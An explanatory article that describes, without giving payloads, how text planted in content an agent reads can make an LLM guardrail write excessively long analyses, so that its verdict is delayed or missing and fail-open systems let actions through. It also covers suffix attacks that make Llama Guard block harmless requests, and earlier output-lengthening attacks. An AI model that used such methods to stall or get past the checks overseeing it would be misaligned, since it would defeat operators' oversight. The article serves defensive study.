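# Compute-exhaustion attacks on LLM-based guardrails

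## How a language-model guardrail reaches a verdict and stops

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers use LLMs to build chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which read web pages and files, call software tools and carry out tasks over many steps. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that decides whether to allow or block a request, a response or an action. This decision is called the verdict. Many guardrails are themselves LLMs, because a list of forbidden words can't be used to judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. In a compute-exhaustion attack, the attacker plants text that makes such a guardrail write far more than normal, so that the verdict comes late or never. Whether the attack can work depends on how the guardrail produces its verdict and what makes it stop writing.

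### Where the check sits

A chatbot's guardrail can act at several points. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training), distinguishes checks that run before the main model receives the request, checks on the model's internal state while it works, and checks on the finished reply. An early check can reject a harmful request before the main model does any computation on it. A late check can weigh the request and the reply together, but it cannot begin until the reply exists. Wang and colleagues consistently measured a longer delay for the late check when they used the same detection model in both positions. If the verdict is "block", the system shows the user a refusal in place of the reply.

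Chatbots can hide some of this delay by running the guardrail alongside the main model, since the system can still discard a reply that nobody has seen. SelfDefend, one of the guardrails in the survey, works this way and added almost nothing to the response time.

An agent's guardrail has to finish its check before the agent acts, because a sent email or a completed payment is hard to take back. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the preprint that describes the compute-exhaustion attack, formalizes this arrangement. At each step, the guardrail receives the record so far (the user's task, what the agent has read, its memory and its earlier actions) and the agent's proposed next action. The agent waits for the verdict, then carries out the action if it is "allow" and halts or makes a new plan if it is "block". The record includes untrusted text from web pages, files,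 tools or other agents, which an attacker may have written.

Commercial agents already use such guardrails. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a classifier that judges each of its coding agent's actions before the action executes, in place of a human approver. In its announcement of the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company warns that it may have a small impact on token consumption, cost and the latency of tool calls.

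The wait recurs at every step. Zhou and colleagues tested ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer. It runs three separate checks on each action, which normally take 12.4 seconds in total. They estimate that a typical desktop task takes 8 to 12 actions, so the checks take about 100 to 150 seconds per task even without an attacker.

### Four kinds of output

For the question of cost, the most useful way to sort guardrails is by what they put out.

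The simplest guardrail design uses fixed rules and no language model. Software checks the request or action for a match against a list of keywords, permissions or tool names. These rules are fast and predictable, but they cannot judge whether an action is safe in its context.

A one-pass classifier processes the whole input once and returns a score, such as the probability that the text is harmful, which the software compares with a threshold. The guardrail in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and feeds it to a simple statistical classifier. LEG, the small classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), also needs only one pass. An attacker can make such a model return the wrong score but can't lengthen its output, because it doesn't generate text.

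Llama Guard, from Meta, is the standard example of a guardrail that writes a short label and then stops. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, further trained a general 7-billion-parameter language model to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes (usually a word or part of a word). If the answer is "unsafe", a second line lists codes for the violated categories. The current version, Llama Guard 4, uses the same format. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, its entire response to a harmless conversation is "safe", and a harmful one gets "unsafe" followed by a line such as "S1,S2", where S1 stands for violent crimes and S2 for non-violent crimes. Developers use one prompt to check the user's messages and another to check the main model's replies.

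A second program then turns this text into a decision. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes one such program, a wrapper for Llama Guard 3 that treats the input as invalid if the word "unsafe" appears anywhere in the generated text, and as valid otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues list Llama Guard with the classifiers that score an input, whereas Wang and colleagues, in a paper that shares two authors with the first, count it among the guardrails built on LLMs. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, supports the second reading, stating that the model "acts as an LLM" and generates text. But according to the card, developers can also take a score from the probability of the first token. Both descriptions can therefore be right. Llama Guard works as a one-pass classifier if the surrounding software stops after reading the first token's probability, and as a text generator with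 very short output if the software lets it write its answer.

The remaining design, usually called a reasoning guardrail, writes an analysis before its verdict. GuardReasoner, one of the guardrails in the survey by Wang and colleagues, works through a request's possible harms step by step before classifying it. WebGuard, which checks the actions of web-browsing agents, fills in a "thought" field before a field for the risk level. Writing the analysis first can improve protection. Wang and colleagues ran nine kinds of jailbreak against a Llama 3 model. With GuardReasoner checking the requests, the attacks succeeded 13.5 percent of the time on average, the lowest figure in the comparison. With the original Llama Guard, they succeeded 22.7 percent of the time, barely below the 23.7 percent with no guardrail.

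The benefit of reasoning is not settled, though. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a reasoning guardrail with ResponseGuard, which writes only a label, and finds that ResponseGuard classifies the main model's responses more accurately. It is less accurate only on images.

Several current guardrails fall between these designs. ShieldAgent writes an analysis of about 170 tokens per check, then an answer, and stops. It is closer to Llama Guard than to GuardReasoner because it was trained to be brief. Both ShieldAgent and Llama Guard are short-verdict classifiers, meaning generative guardrails trained to write a label or a brief analysis and then stop. The guardrail in *Protect* (2025) reverses the usual order by writing the label before the explanation, so the system can act on the label while the explanation is still arriving. Anthropic's classifier first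 runs a filter that answers with a single token, then writes out a chain of reasoning only for the actions that the filter flags.

Some newer guardrails reason without generating text. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes CoLaGuard, which performs a fixed number of computation steps on its internal state and then predicts its labels. *RealGuard* (2026) follows the same principle and reports cutting reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167.

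### What ends the writing

A generative guardrail writes its answer one token at a time, with no length fixed in advance. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software either samples a token from those probabilities or takes the most probable one. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again. Without a stopping condition, this loop would never end.

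Generation normally ends when the model produces a stop token, a special token that it learned in training to place at the end of an output. Llama Guard 4 uses the end-of-turn token of the Llama family. The stop token is a candidate at every step, so the model stops when the text so far makes an ending the likely continuation. An ending is almost certain after the word "safe" if the model was trained on thousands of answers that end there, but it is unlikely halfway through a numbered list.

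Operators can add two limits from outside the model. The first is a generation cap, which the serving software uses to limit how many tokens the model can write in one call. The sample code in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* sets it at 40, ample for one word and a few category codes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with ShieldAgent, the longest outputs ended at a cap of 4,096. The second is a timeout, which limits how long the system waits for a verdict. Zhou and colleagues tried one of 30 seconds in their tests of web agents. Unlike the cap, which applies regardless of how fast tokens arrive, the timeout also counts network delays and any time the request spends waiting for a free processor.

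Neither limit produces a verdict. If a guardrail writes its label first, stopping it after the first token loses only the category codes or the explanation. A reasoning guardrail puts its verdict last, so stopping it early leaves an unfinished analysis with no decision. The surrounding system must then either let the action proceed (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed).

### What a check costs in time

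The time for one check is roughly

latency ≈ time to read the input + (number of output tokens × time per output token)

The two parts behave differently because a language model can process its input tokens together, in a stage called prefill, but has to produce its output tokens one after another, each with a new run of the model. The formula leaves out queues, network delays and the slow rise in time per token as the text grows, but it is close enough to compare designs.

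*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail at one end of the range. It emits a single token, allow or block, so nearly all of its latency comes from reading the input. Its engineers aim to keep 90 percent of calls under 100 milliseconds, partly by caching the model's processing of the fixed part of the prompt so that it only has to read the new request or response.

ShieldAgent illustrates the other part of the formula. Its three checks produce about 504 tokens in 12.4 seconds, or at most 25 milliseconds per token, since the total includes reading time. At that speed, 100 more tokens take 2.5 seconds, many times the total time allowed for a *Persona Guardrail* call.

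The difference between input and output tokens that matters most for an attack on availability is that software can count only the input tokens before the check begins. It can then refuse or trim an input that is too long; *Persona Guardrail* limits the context to 4,096 tokens. The number of output tokens is unknown until the model has written them. For fixed rules, one-pass classifiers and single-token guardrails, the length of the input therefore determines most of the computation in advance. The computation in CoLaGuard's reasoning stage is also mostly set in advance, because it grows with the number of internal steps the operator has chosen. Output length varies in short-verdict classifiers and reasoning guardrails. Training keeps it small in short-verdict classifiers, while reasoning guardrails are designed to write at length.

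The following figures come from normal operation, without an attack.

| Guardrail | What it puts out | Time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | A one-pass classification | 8 to 15 ms, depending on model size | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| Reflex-Guard (logistic regression) | A score | 53 ms on average | *Reflex-Guard* |
| RealGuard-8B | Labels, after reasoning without text | 57 ms | *RealGuard* |
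| ResponseGuard | A label | 68 ms | *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* |
| WebGuard | A short "thought", then a risk level | 1.28 s per step | Zhou and colleagues |
| Reasoning guardrail compared with ResponseGuard | About 238 tokens | About 10 s (median) | *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* |
| ShieldAgent | Three checks of about 170 tokens each | 12.4 s for all three | Zhou and colleagues |

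These measurements come from different processors and inputs, so small gaps between rows mean nothing. Comparisons within one paper are safer. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares its reasoning guardrail, ARBITER, with a guardrail that doesn't reason, using the same 500 prompts and the same type of processor. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as the other guardrail's 0.067 seconds. ResponseGuard's reasoning counterpart takes about 150 times as long as ResponseGuard. The ARBITER paper also cites Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), who isolated the effect of reasoning length. Unrestricted reasoning added 170.7 percent to a guardrail's latency, and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9 percent.

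The LEG paper lists GuardReasoner at 26 to 36 milliseconds per input and Llama Guard 3 at over 57, both taken from other papers. It is odd that GuardReasoner would be faster, since it writes out its reasoning. Its figure is plausibly the time for a large batch divided by the number of inputs, which would measure throughput rather than how long one user waits. Wang and colleagues measured the added delay directly and found GuardReasoner among the slowest guardrails they tested, while most of the others added no more than about half a second.

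Some requests also take much longer than the average. *Reflex-Guard* generates no text and averages 53 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred took 326 milliseconds or longer. An operator who sets a timeout has to allow for these ordinary delays.

### A simple model of stopping

A little arithmetic shows how strongly the length of an output depends on the stop token. Suppose that the model has the same chance h of stopping at every token. It writes the first token for certain, the second with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The expected length is the sum of these probabilities, which comes to

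expected length = 1/h

With a generation cap of T tokens the sum breaks off after T terms:

expected length under the cap = (1 − (1 − h)^T)/h

If the chance of stopping at each token, h, is 1/170, the expected length is 170 tokens, about what ShieldAgent writes in one check. A cap of 4,096 tokens then makes no practical difference, because almost no output gets that long. If h falls to 1/1,700, the expected length rises to 1,700 tokens without the cap and about 1,550 with it, and about 9 percent of outputs reach the cap. If h falls to 1/17,000, the expected length with the cap is about 3,640 tokens, and nearly four in five outputs reach the cap.

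A timeout can take effect well before the cap does. At 25 milliseconds per token, a 30-second timeout allows about 1,200 tokens. Fewer than one check in a thousand would still be generating tokens at that point if h = 1/170, compared with about half if h = 1/1,700.

In real models, the chance of stopping, h, varies from token to token. In Llama Guard it is close to zero at the first token, where the label has to go, and close to one right after the word "safe". In a reasoning guardrail it stays low throughout the analysis and jumps after the verdict. The formula for a constant h therefore gives a sense of scale, not a prediction for any particular guardrail. Even when h varies, the expected length is the sum, over all positions, of the chance that the model gets that far without stopping. For a reasoning guardrail, nearly all of that sum comes from the analysis. The compute needed for a check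 therefore depends on when the model moves from analysis to verdict, which depends in part on the text being checked.

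## Why raising the cost of a check differs from changing its verdict

Zhou and colleagues observe that most earlier work on guardrails concerns whether the verdict is correct. A compute-exhaustion attack can succeed even when the verdict is correct, and it can also leave the system without a verdict.

### Four ways a check can fail

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills, and an employee asks it to pay an invoice for office supplies. The agent reads the account number on the invoice and proposes a transfer. Before any money moves, a guardrail reads the request, the invoice and the proposed transfer, then allows or blocks the payment.

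If a criminal has replaced the account number on the invoice and the guardrail allows the transfer, it has let harmful content through, which is a false negative. Jailbreak research concentrates on this failure. In *Overflip*, for example, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) got five of nine small guardrails to relabel at least one malicious prompt as harmless.

Now suppose that the invoice is genuine and the guardrail blocks the transfer anyway. This is a false positive, and the supplier goes unpaid.

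In the remaining two cases, the guardrail does not reach a wrong verdict. In one, it correctly allows the genuine payment but takes twelve minutes, missing the bank's deadline. In the other, a generation cap or a timeout ends the check before it reaches a verdict. A fail-open system then sends the money by default, while a fail-closed system holds it.

| Outcome | Guardrail's verdict | Effect in the example | Measurement that reveals it |
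|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content passed | Wrong | The criminal receives the money | False-negative rate |
| Harmless content blocked | Wrong | The supplier goes unpaid | False-positive rate |
| Correct verdict, too late | Right | The payment misses its deadline | Time per check |
| No verdict | None | The system's default decides | Share of checks that end without a verdict |

A compute-exhaustion attack aims to make a guardrail's verdict late or missing, and the operator's settings determine which occurs. If the guardrail's analysis takes two minutes, a system that waits gets a late verdict, and a system with a 30-second timeout gets none.

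### What counts as success for the attacker

Zhou and colleagues define success by length. They compare the guardrail's reasoning on a harmless input with its reasoning on the same input after the attacker has added the payload. The attack succeeds if

reasoning length with the payload / reasoning length without it ≥ ρ

where ρ is a threshold that the definition leaves open. In their main experiments, they count the characters in the part of the output that holds the analysis.

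The verdict does not appear in this formula, and the paper states that the attack can succeed even when the guardrail answers "block". Suppose the invoice with the criminal's account number also carries a payload, and the guardrail writes forty times its usual analysis before blocking the transfer. An accuracy test would record a correct detection, even though the attacker has succeeded by the length criterion.

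In the paper's second version of the criterion, the attack succeeds when the guardrail's latency or reasoning length exceeds a budget the operator has set. The paper calls the two versions equivalent, but they can disagree. At ShieldAgent's speed, a 30-second timeout allows about 1,200 tokens. A guardrail that normally writes 100 tokens stays within that limit even if an attack multiplies its output by ten, while one that normally writes 1,000 exceeds it with a 30 percent increase. The ratio is better for comparing attacks across guardrails because it does not depend on hardware speed, but an operator needs the budget to know whether the agent will stall.

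Both versions are based on what the paper calls bounded availability, the requirement that the guardrail return a verdict within a predictable amount of computation and time. The guardrail must also meet the usual safety requirement of blocking harmful actions and allowing harmless ones.

### Denying service through wrong verdicts

An attacker can also make a guarded system unusable without slowing it down. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) describes an attack that makes a guardrail block harmless requests. This is false-positive denial, in which the attacker deliberately causes the second outcome in the table at scale.

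In the main attack design, the victim's software combines the user's input with a stored template and sends the result to the server. The attacker alters the template, for instance by exploiting a software vulnerability or tricking the user into adopting a malicious one, so that every request includes a short extra string. An automated search selects strings that make the guardrail answer "unsafe" but are short and not obviously harmful to a person who inspects the template.

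The attack is most effective when the attacker has the guardrail's parameters, which are public for Llama Guard. The researchers optimized the attack strings on one set of harmless requests and tested them on another. The requests included general questions, programming tasks, mathematics, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. Strings of English words averaging 30 characters, placed at the end of each request, made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4 percent of the test requests.

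Strings not restricted to English words blocked 98.8 percent of requests when placed at the end and 83.5 percent when placed at a random position. The attack worked better on short requests than on long ones, and better on newer versions of Llama Guard. Averaged over the paper's seven settings, the success rate was about 76 percent on the original model and about 93 percent on Llama Guard 3.

Attackers without access to the parameters did worse, but they could still block up to 86.6 percent of requests by querying Llama Guard 3 and observing its answers. On GPT-4o, a general chat model that refuses requests itself, the best figure was 15.5 percent, and strings optimized for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes a model harder to fool in this way. The experiment does not test that explanation, because GPT-4o normally answers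 without a separate reasoning stage. If the explanation is right, there is a trade-off, because compute-exhaustion attacks lengthen the same reasoning that protects a guardrail from false-positive denial.

False-positive denial adds almost no computation. Thirty characters add perhaps ten tokens to the input, and Llama Guard's "unsafe" answer is only a few tokens longer than "safe". If the guardrail checks requests before they reach the main model, total computation falls because the main model doesn't write a reply. These points follow from Llama Guard's output format; the paper reports success rates and string lengths, but not processing times.

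The length criterion would classify this attack as a failure, with a ratio close to one, even though nearly every user loses access. A generation cap or a timeout would not help, since each check finishes on time. "Denial of service" describes what the user experiences, and both attacks can cause it. They need different countermeasures because one changes the verdict and the other delays it.

The two attacks also require different access. The attacker in the 97.4 percent result has changed the victim's own template. In the setting Zhou and colleagues study, the attacker only has to place text where an agent will later read it. The 97.4 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often planted text on a web page could make a guardrail block an agent's actions.

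### The argument for a separate threat

The case for treating compute exhaustion as a threat of its own has three premises:

1. Accuracy tests do not measure cost.
2. A guardrail can be accurate and still be unusable.
3. Fixes for wrong verdicts do not limit how much the guardrail writes.

If all three hold, a developer who has tested and improved a guardrail's accuracy still doesn't know how much compute it can use in the worst case. The guardrail needs a separate test of its compute use and a limit on it.

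The premise about accuracy tests is true almost by definition. Accuracy is the share of checks that return the right verdict, so a correct verdict counts the same after two seconds as after twelve minutes. A tester could count late verdicts as errors, but would first have to choose a deadline, which would be the separate limit on the resources a check may use that the argument is meant to justify.

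*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example of how an attack can raise the cost of an answer without making it less accurate. A model has to multiply 12 by 13. Normally it calculates 156 and answers. Under attack, it calculates 156, checks the result twice and gives the same answer. A grader who sees only the answers would find no difference, but the operator pays for the additional tokens.

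Such a delay can make a guardrail unusable if an agent must wait for each verdict before acting. The longest single check that Zhou and colleagues recorded took 730.8 seconds, just over twelve minutes, which few users would accept before a click or a payment. If the guardrail instead reviews actions afterward, for example to compile a report for a security team, a slow check costs money but does not hold up the agent's work. The second premise is therefore true of guardrails that agents wait for, and weaker for others.

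The premise about fixes is the most open to dispute, though some direct evidence supports it. Zhou and colleagues gave their payloads to a small classifier that detects prompt injection, a common filter in front of guardrails. The classifier assigned the payloads an injection probability below 0.001, compared with 1.0 for classic injection patterns. But it dates from 2024, before this attack existed, and a filter trained on suitable examples might do better.

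Defences against false-positive denial give a second example. Zhang and colleagues tried random changes to the input and a protective prompt optimized to counter the attack. Both reduced the attack's success, but the guardrail then caught fewer than 30 percent of the unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 percent of the harmless ones. Neither method sets a maximum output length, so even a version that restored every verdict would not limit the compute a check uses.

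Some measures address both wrong verdicts and long outputs. For example, a developer can train a guardrail to answer in one word, or remove untrusted text from its input. But a fix for wrong verdicts does not guarantee a limit on output length.

There is also good evidence that limiting output length does not guarantee correct verdicts. Llama Guard generates only a few tokens, and false-positive denial still works on it. The small classifiers that He and colleagues tested generate no text, yet several still changed their verdicts. Either compute use or accuracy can fail without the other, which supports treating them separately better than the third premise does alone.

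### Prompt injection as a route and as an aim

A sceptic could object that compute exhaustion is prompt injection under a new name. In a prompt injection, a model treats text in its input as an instruction, which neither the developer nor the user intended. The injection is indirect if the text comes from third-party content, such as a web page. Compute exhaustion appears to fit this description, because the guardrail treats part of the planted text as directions for its own analysis.

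The usual definitions of prompt injection are broad enough to include compute exhaustion. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) keeps a list of the main risks in LLM applications. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is published alongside a one-line summary of the prompt injection entry. The summary covers prompts that alter a model's "behavior or output in unintended ways", which includes prompts that make a guardrail write an analysis forty times the normal length.

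The objection is right about how the attack reaches the guardrail. Zhou and colleagues write that their attacker needs the same capability as one using indirect prompt injection. The attacker can publish text that an agent may later read, but cannot choose the user's task, see the guardrail's instructions or change its settings. After planting the text, the attacker can observe only outward signs, such as a delay, a timeout or whether the action eventually goes through.

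But "prompt injection" often also refers to the aim of making the model take an unsafe action or reach a different decision. In the invoice example, a criminal might plant text that gets the guardrail to approve a false account number. A competitor of the supplier might plant text in the same place to keep the guardrail writing past the deadline, which doesn't require a wrong verdict.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the non-profit research organization MITRE, distinguishes between the two. Its entry *Agentic Resource Consumption* describes attackers who make an agent waste money and computation on unnecessary tool calls, and lists prompt injection as one way to do so. The entry concerns the agent's tool calls, not its guardrail, but it treats prompt injection as a method that can serve more than one purpose.

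Attackers can also make a model use more compute without giving it any instructions. MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* mentions "sponge examples", inputs to vision and language models that maximize energy use and decision time. An image classifier follows no instructions, so an attack on its running time cannot be a form of prompt injection. Prompt injection is one way to pursue the more general aim of increasing compute use.

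Defences that keep untrusted text away from the guardrail, or stop the guardrail from following instructions in it, protect against both delayed checks and changed verdicts. A defence that only looks for signs of a changed decision, such as an unexpected account number, may miss a payload that only causes delay.

### When the verdict changes as well

Another objection comes from the experiments themselves. If the attack really leaves verdicts alone, no verdict should change, and yet some did.

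The clearest case is OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that Zhou and colleagues tested on tasks from real software projects. OpenHands has no separate guardrail model, so the model that writes the code also rates the risk of each of its actions as low, medium or high. Without an attack, it gave no high ratings. With two of the three kinds of payload, it rated legitimate actions as medium or high risk. Zhou and colleagues note that such ratings would block ordinary development work, but they do not say how many actions received false ratings.

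These false ratings are the same kind of error Zhang and colleagues set out to cause. An operator who saw only the blocked actions could not tell which attack was responsible. So in practice, one planted text can both lengthen a check and change its result.

However, the case has limited bearing on separate guardrails. In OpenHands, the planted text affects a model that is trying to complete a programming task and assess its own risk at the same time. The researchers also changed the payload for this setup so that it presented conflicting information about risk. Text that makes an action's risk hard to judge can plausibly raise the rating directly, whether or not the model writes more. Separating the effect of the conflicting information from that of longer output would require comparing ratings at equal output lengths, which the reported results do not allow.

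The evidence from web agents is weaker. With WebGuard as the guardrail and no attack, an agent completed 5 of 10 shopping tasks. Under attack, it completed 4 if the system waited for every verdict and 6 if actions went ahead after a timeout. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase from 5 to 6 to the timeout, which let legitimate actions go ahead when the guardrail would have wrongly blocked them. They may be right, but a difference of one task in ten could easily be chance.

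The attack sometimes affects verdicts, as the objection shows, but the distinction still holds because it concerns what an attack needs to succeed. Compute exhaustion succeeds if the check runs long enough, whatever the verdict, though false ratings add to the damage.

The main experiments across eight models report the length of the guardrails' reasoning but not the accuracy of their final verdicts, so it is unknown how often a guardrail under attack reaches the correct verdict too late. If most long analyses also ended in wrong verdicts, an accuracy test that included these payloads would catch much of the problem.

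### Where the official catalogues place it

Security teams often organize their work around published threat lists, so it matters whether those lists include this attack. No entry in the OWASP and ATLAS pages discussed here describes planted text that uses up a guardrail's compute, but several cover parts of the attack.

An attack that makes a check use more compute falls under unbounded consumption in OWASP's 2025 list. The category covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled computations on a model, with consequences such as denial of service and financial loss. Its examples include resource-intensive queries, which are unusually demanding inputs that take a long time to process.

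The OWASP definition describes the harm well but the attacker less well. It concerns users who send too many requests or requests that use too many resources, and one of its remedies is to limit the number of requests from each source. In a compute-exhaustion attack on a guardrail, the request comes from a legitimate agent with a legitimate task. Each check can become longer without any increase in the number of checks, so a limit on requests would not detect the attack and might slow down the victim instead.

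OWASP also recommends timeouts and "graceful degradation", which means keeping some of a system's functions running when it is overloaded. This is sensible for a chatbot, where the worst result is an incomplete answer, but a guardrail that loses some of its functions provides less protection. The entry also doesn't specify whether an action should proceed when its safety check times out.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on August 3. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, unbounded consumption has risen from tenth to sixth, and prompt injection is first. The two remain separate categories, even though the same planted text can fall under both.

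ATLAS has a closer match in resource-intensive queries, which MITRE describes as inputs designed to increase the computation a model needs, including requests for extremely long outputs and prompts that require complex reasoning. MITRE adds that a few such queries may be harder to detect than a flood of ordinary ones. This description fits an attack in which a single document can occupy a guardrail for minutes.

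The technique's position in the catalogue suits the attack less well. MITRE lists it as a subtype of *Cost Harvesting*, whose purpose is to harm the victim financially, although that entry also mentions saturated queues and delays for legitimate users. The purpose of an attacker who wants to stop an agent is closer to *Denial of AI Service*. That entry opens with floods of requests but also includes inputs that demand "heavy amounts of useless compute". A team that records incidents by ATLAS technique would reasonably use both labels, one for the method and one for the purpose.

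False-positive denial is harder to classify. The closest of these entries is MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, in which attackers trigger many detections. That technique wastes the time of the human analysts who review the detections, whereas the attack on Llama Guard harms users whose requests the system refuses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out a broader taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy classifies attackers' goals by whether they try to violate availability, integrity or privacy. It lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately, as categories of attack on generative AI. Cisco, which co-authored the 2025 update, notes that the previous edition already grouped attacks on predictive models by the same three objectives.

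This scheme separates the attacker's goal from the kind of attack, a distinction missing from the prompt injection objection. Compute exhaustion is an attack on availability that can use indirect prompt injection. An attack that gets a false account number past the guardrail violates integrity, and it may also use indirect prompt injection. False-positive denial involves both properties, because the attacker corrupts the guardrail's decisions to make the service unavailable.

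## How an input keeps a reasoning guardrail writing

Researchers have known for years how to make a general-purpose language model write far more than a request needs. Zhou and colleagues tried six of the published methods on a guardrail, and none lengthened its analysis by more than about a fifth. The likely reason they failed also helps explain Zhou and colleagues' own method, which plants text that looks like part of the guardrail's task.

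### Earlier attacks on general models

An attacker can prolong an output by making the stop token less likely, which reduces h in the stopping formula. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses full access to a model's parameters to compute short prompts that have this effect throughout the output. These prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer on 13 open models. LLaMA-30B reached its limit of 2,048 tokens on 12 percent of ordinary inputs and 95 percent of Engorgio inputs.

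The effect is fragile, though. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of StableLM's outputs that reached the limit fell from 98 to 33 percent. Outputs tended to be either long enough to reach the limit or brief replies saying that the model had not understood.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) gives the model extra work by adding a decoy problem to a document that an application retrieves to answer a user's question. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning, which users normally don't see, and then answers the question much as it would have without the decoy. On three sets of questions, reasoning tokens increased by factors of up to 13, 46 and 12. The factor of 46 is high largely because the model normally reasons so briefly on the second set. OpenAI's o1 used a little over 7,000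 reasoning tokens under attack on each of the first two sets, but it normally used about 570 on the first and only 160 on the second.

Problems that are hard for people did not always produce the longest reasoning. Three reasoning models averaged 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a model reasons longest when it can check each small step, find a mistake and go back.

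An input can also make a model repeat a short segment of its own output over and over. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed such inputs in *LoopLLM*. Across 12 open chat models, the stronger version of their attack produced outputs averaging 70 to 100 percent of the generation cap, depending on the model. The same models normally wrote a few hundred tokens.

An attacker does not need access to the victim model's parameters. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found their prompts using only a model's public interface and the length of its replies. They then attacked their own 16-processor server, where five requests a minute were enough to cut throughput to as little as 1 percent of normal and raise response times up to a hundredfold.

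In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that cause long reasoning. The prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens across ten models, three of them commercial, which was 6 to 7 times as many as ordinary queries produced. They also simulated a service in which 10 percent of traffic was malicious and each response could run to about 32,000 tokens. The malicious requests took 64.3 percent of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle.

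The main figures from these papers measure different things:

| Attack | How the text reaches the model | Reported effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | The attacker's own prompt | 2 to 13 times the output length | Ordinary prompts |
| OverThink | A document the application retrieves | Up to 46 times the reasoning tokens | The same questions with clean documents |
| LoopLLM | The attacker's own prompt | 70 to 100 percent of the cap | The generation cap |
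| ThinkTrap | The attacker's own prompt | Up to 100 times the response time | The same server without the attack |
| ReasoningBomb | The attacker's own prompt | 286.7 times as many tokens | The length of the attacker's prompt |

ReasoningBomb's 286.7 is the ratio of output to input, not the amplification over a harmless request. The comparable figure is the 6 to 7 given above. ReasoningBomb is a preprint, while LoopLLM appeared at AAAI and ThinkTrap at NDSS, both peer-reviewed conferences. Zhou and colleagues cite Engorgio and OverThink as papers from ICLR, which is also peer-reviewed.

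### Why these attacks carry over poorly

A general assistant tries to carry out the tasks in its input. A guardrail's prompt template limits it to judging whether a proposed action is safe, and its training may reinforce that limit. Zhou and colleagues call this task confinement. Suppose someone prints a Sudoku on the invoice from the earlier example. An assistant might try to solve it. The guardrail only has to decide whether the transfer matches the employee's request, which doesn't depend on the solution, so it treats the puzzle as data to inspect. It may note that the puzzle is odd, but it doesn't try to solve it.

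Kumar and colleagues found that even a general model tends to ignore a decoy problem if the planted text simply tells it to solve the problem in its reasoning. In one failed attempt, the model's reasoning described the decoy as inappropriate. A guardrail has less reason to engage with a decoy, since its task doesn't require solving problems that appear in a document.

Computed strings have a different weakness, because they depend on the particular model and the text around them. In the LoopLLM paper, Li and colleagues ran Engorgio on two models that were continuing a text, and 74 and 82 percent of the inputs succeeded. When they placed the attack in the chat format that separates a user's message from the model's reply, the success rate on 12 chat models was only 1 to 10 percent, even though an input counted as a success if only 3 of 16 attempts reached the cap. A guardrail's template puts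 still more text around the attacker's input.

Zhou and colleagues tested the six methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They turned it into a guardrail with the prompt template of ToolSafe, a system for checking agents' tool calls. Four of the methods were Engorgio, OverThink, ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb. The other two were CRABS, which automates the search for prompts that produce long outputs, and RECUR, which exploits a reasoning model's tendency to reflect on its own work. They placed each method's payloads in the same agent record and reported the longest analysis that each method produced.

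The guardrail wrote a 1,984-character analysis of a harmless input of matching length. Engorgio and ThinkTrap increased the analysis to 1.11 times that length, CRABS to 1.14, OverThink to 1.15, RECUR to 1.16 and ReasoningBomb to 1.20. These attacks added between 223 and 395 characters, a few sentences at most. Zhou and colleagues regard these increases as normal variation, whereas their own payload produced an analysis of 61,981 characters.

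The paper reports an amplification of 27.7 for its own payload, but 61,981 divided by 1,984 is 31.2. A ratio of 27.7 implies a benign length of about 2,240 characters, so it probably comes from a different baseline run. With that baseline, the six earlier methods would fall between 0.99 and 1.06, and the new method's amplification is far larger than theirs with either baseline.

It is less clear how much the comparison shows about guardrails in general. It covers one model and one template, and Zhou and colleagues could only partly reproduce RECUR and ThinkTrap because the code was not public. They did not test LoopLLM, whose mechanism is closest to their own. They also designed their payloads for guardrails, whereas the earlier methods were built for general models.

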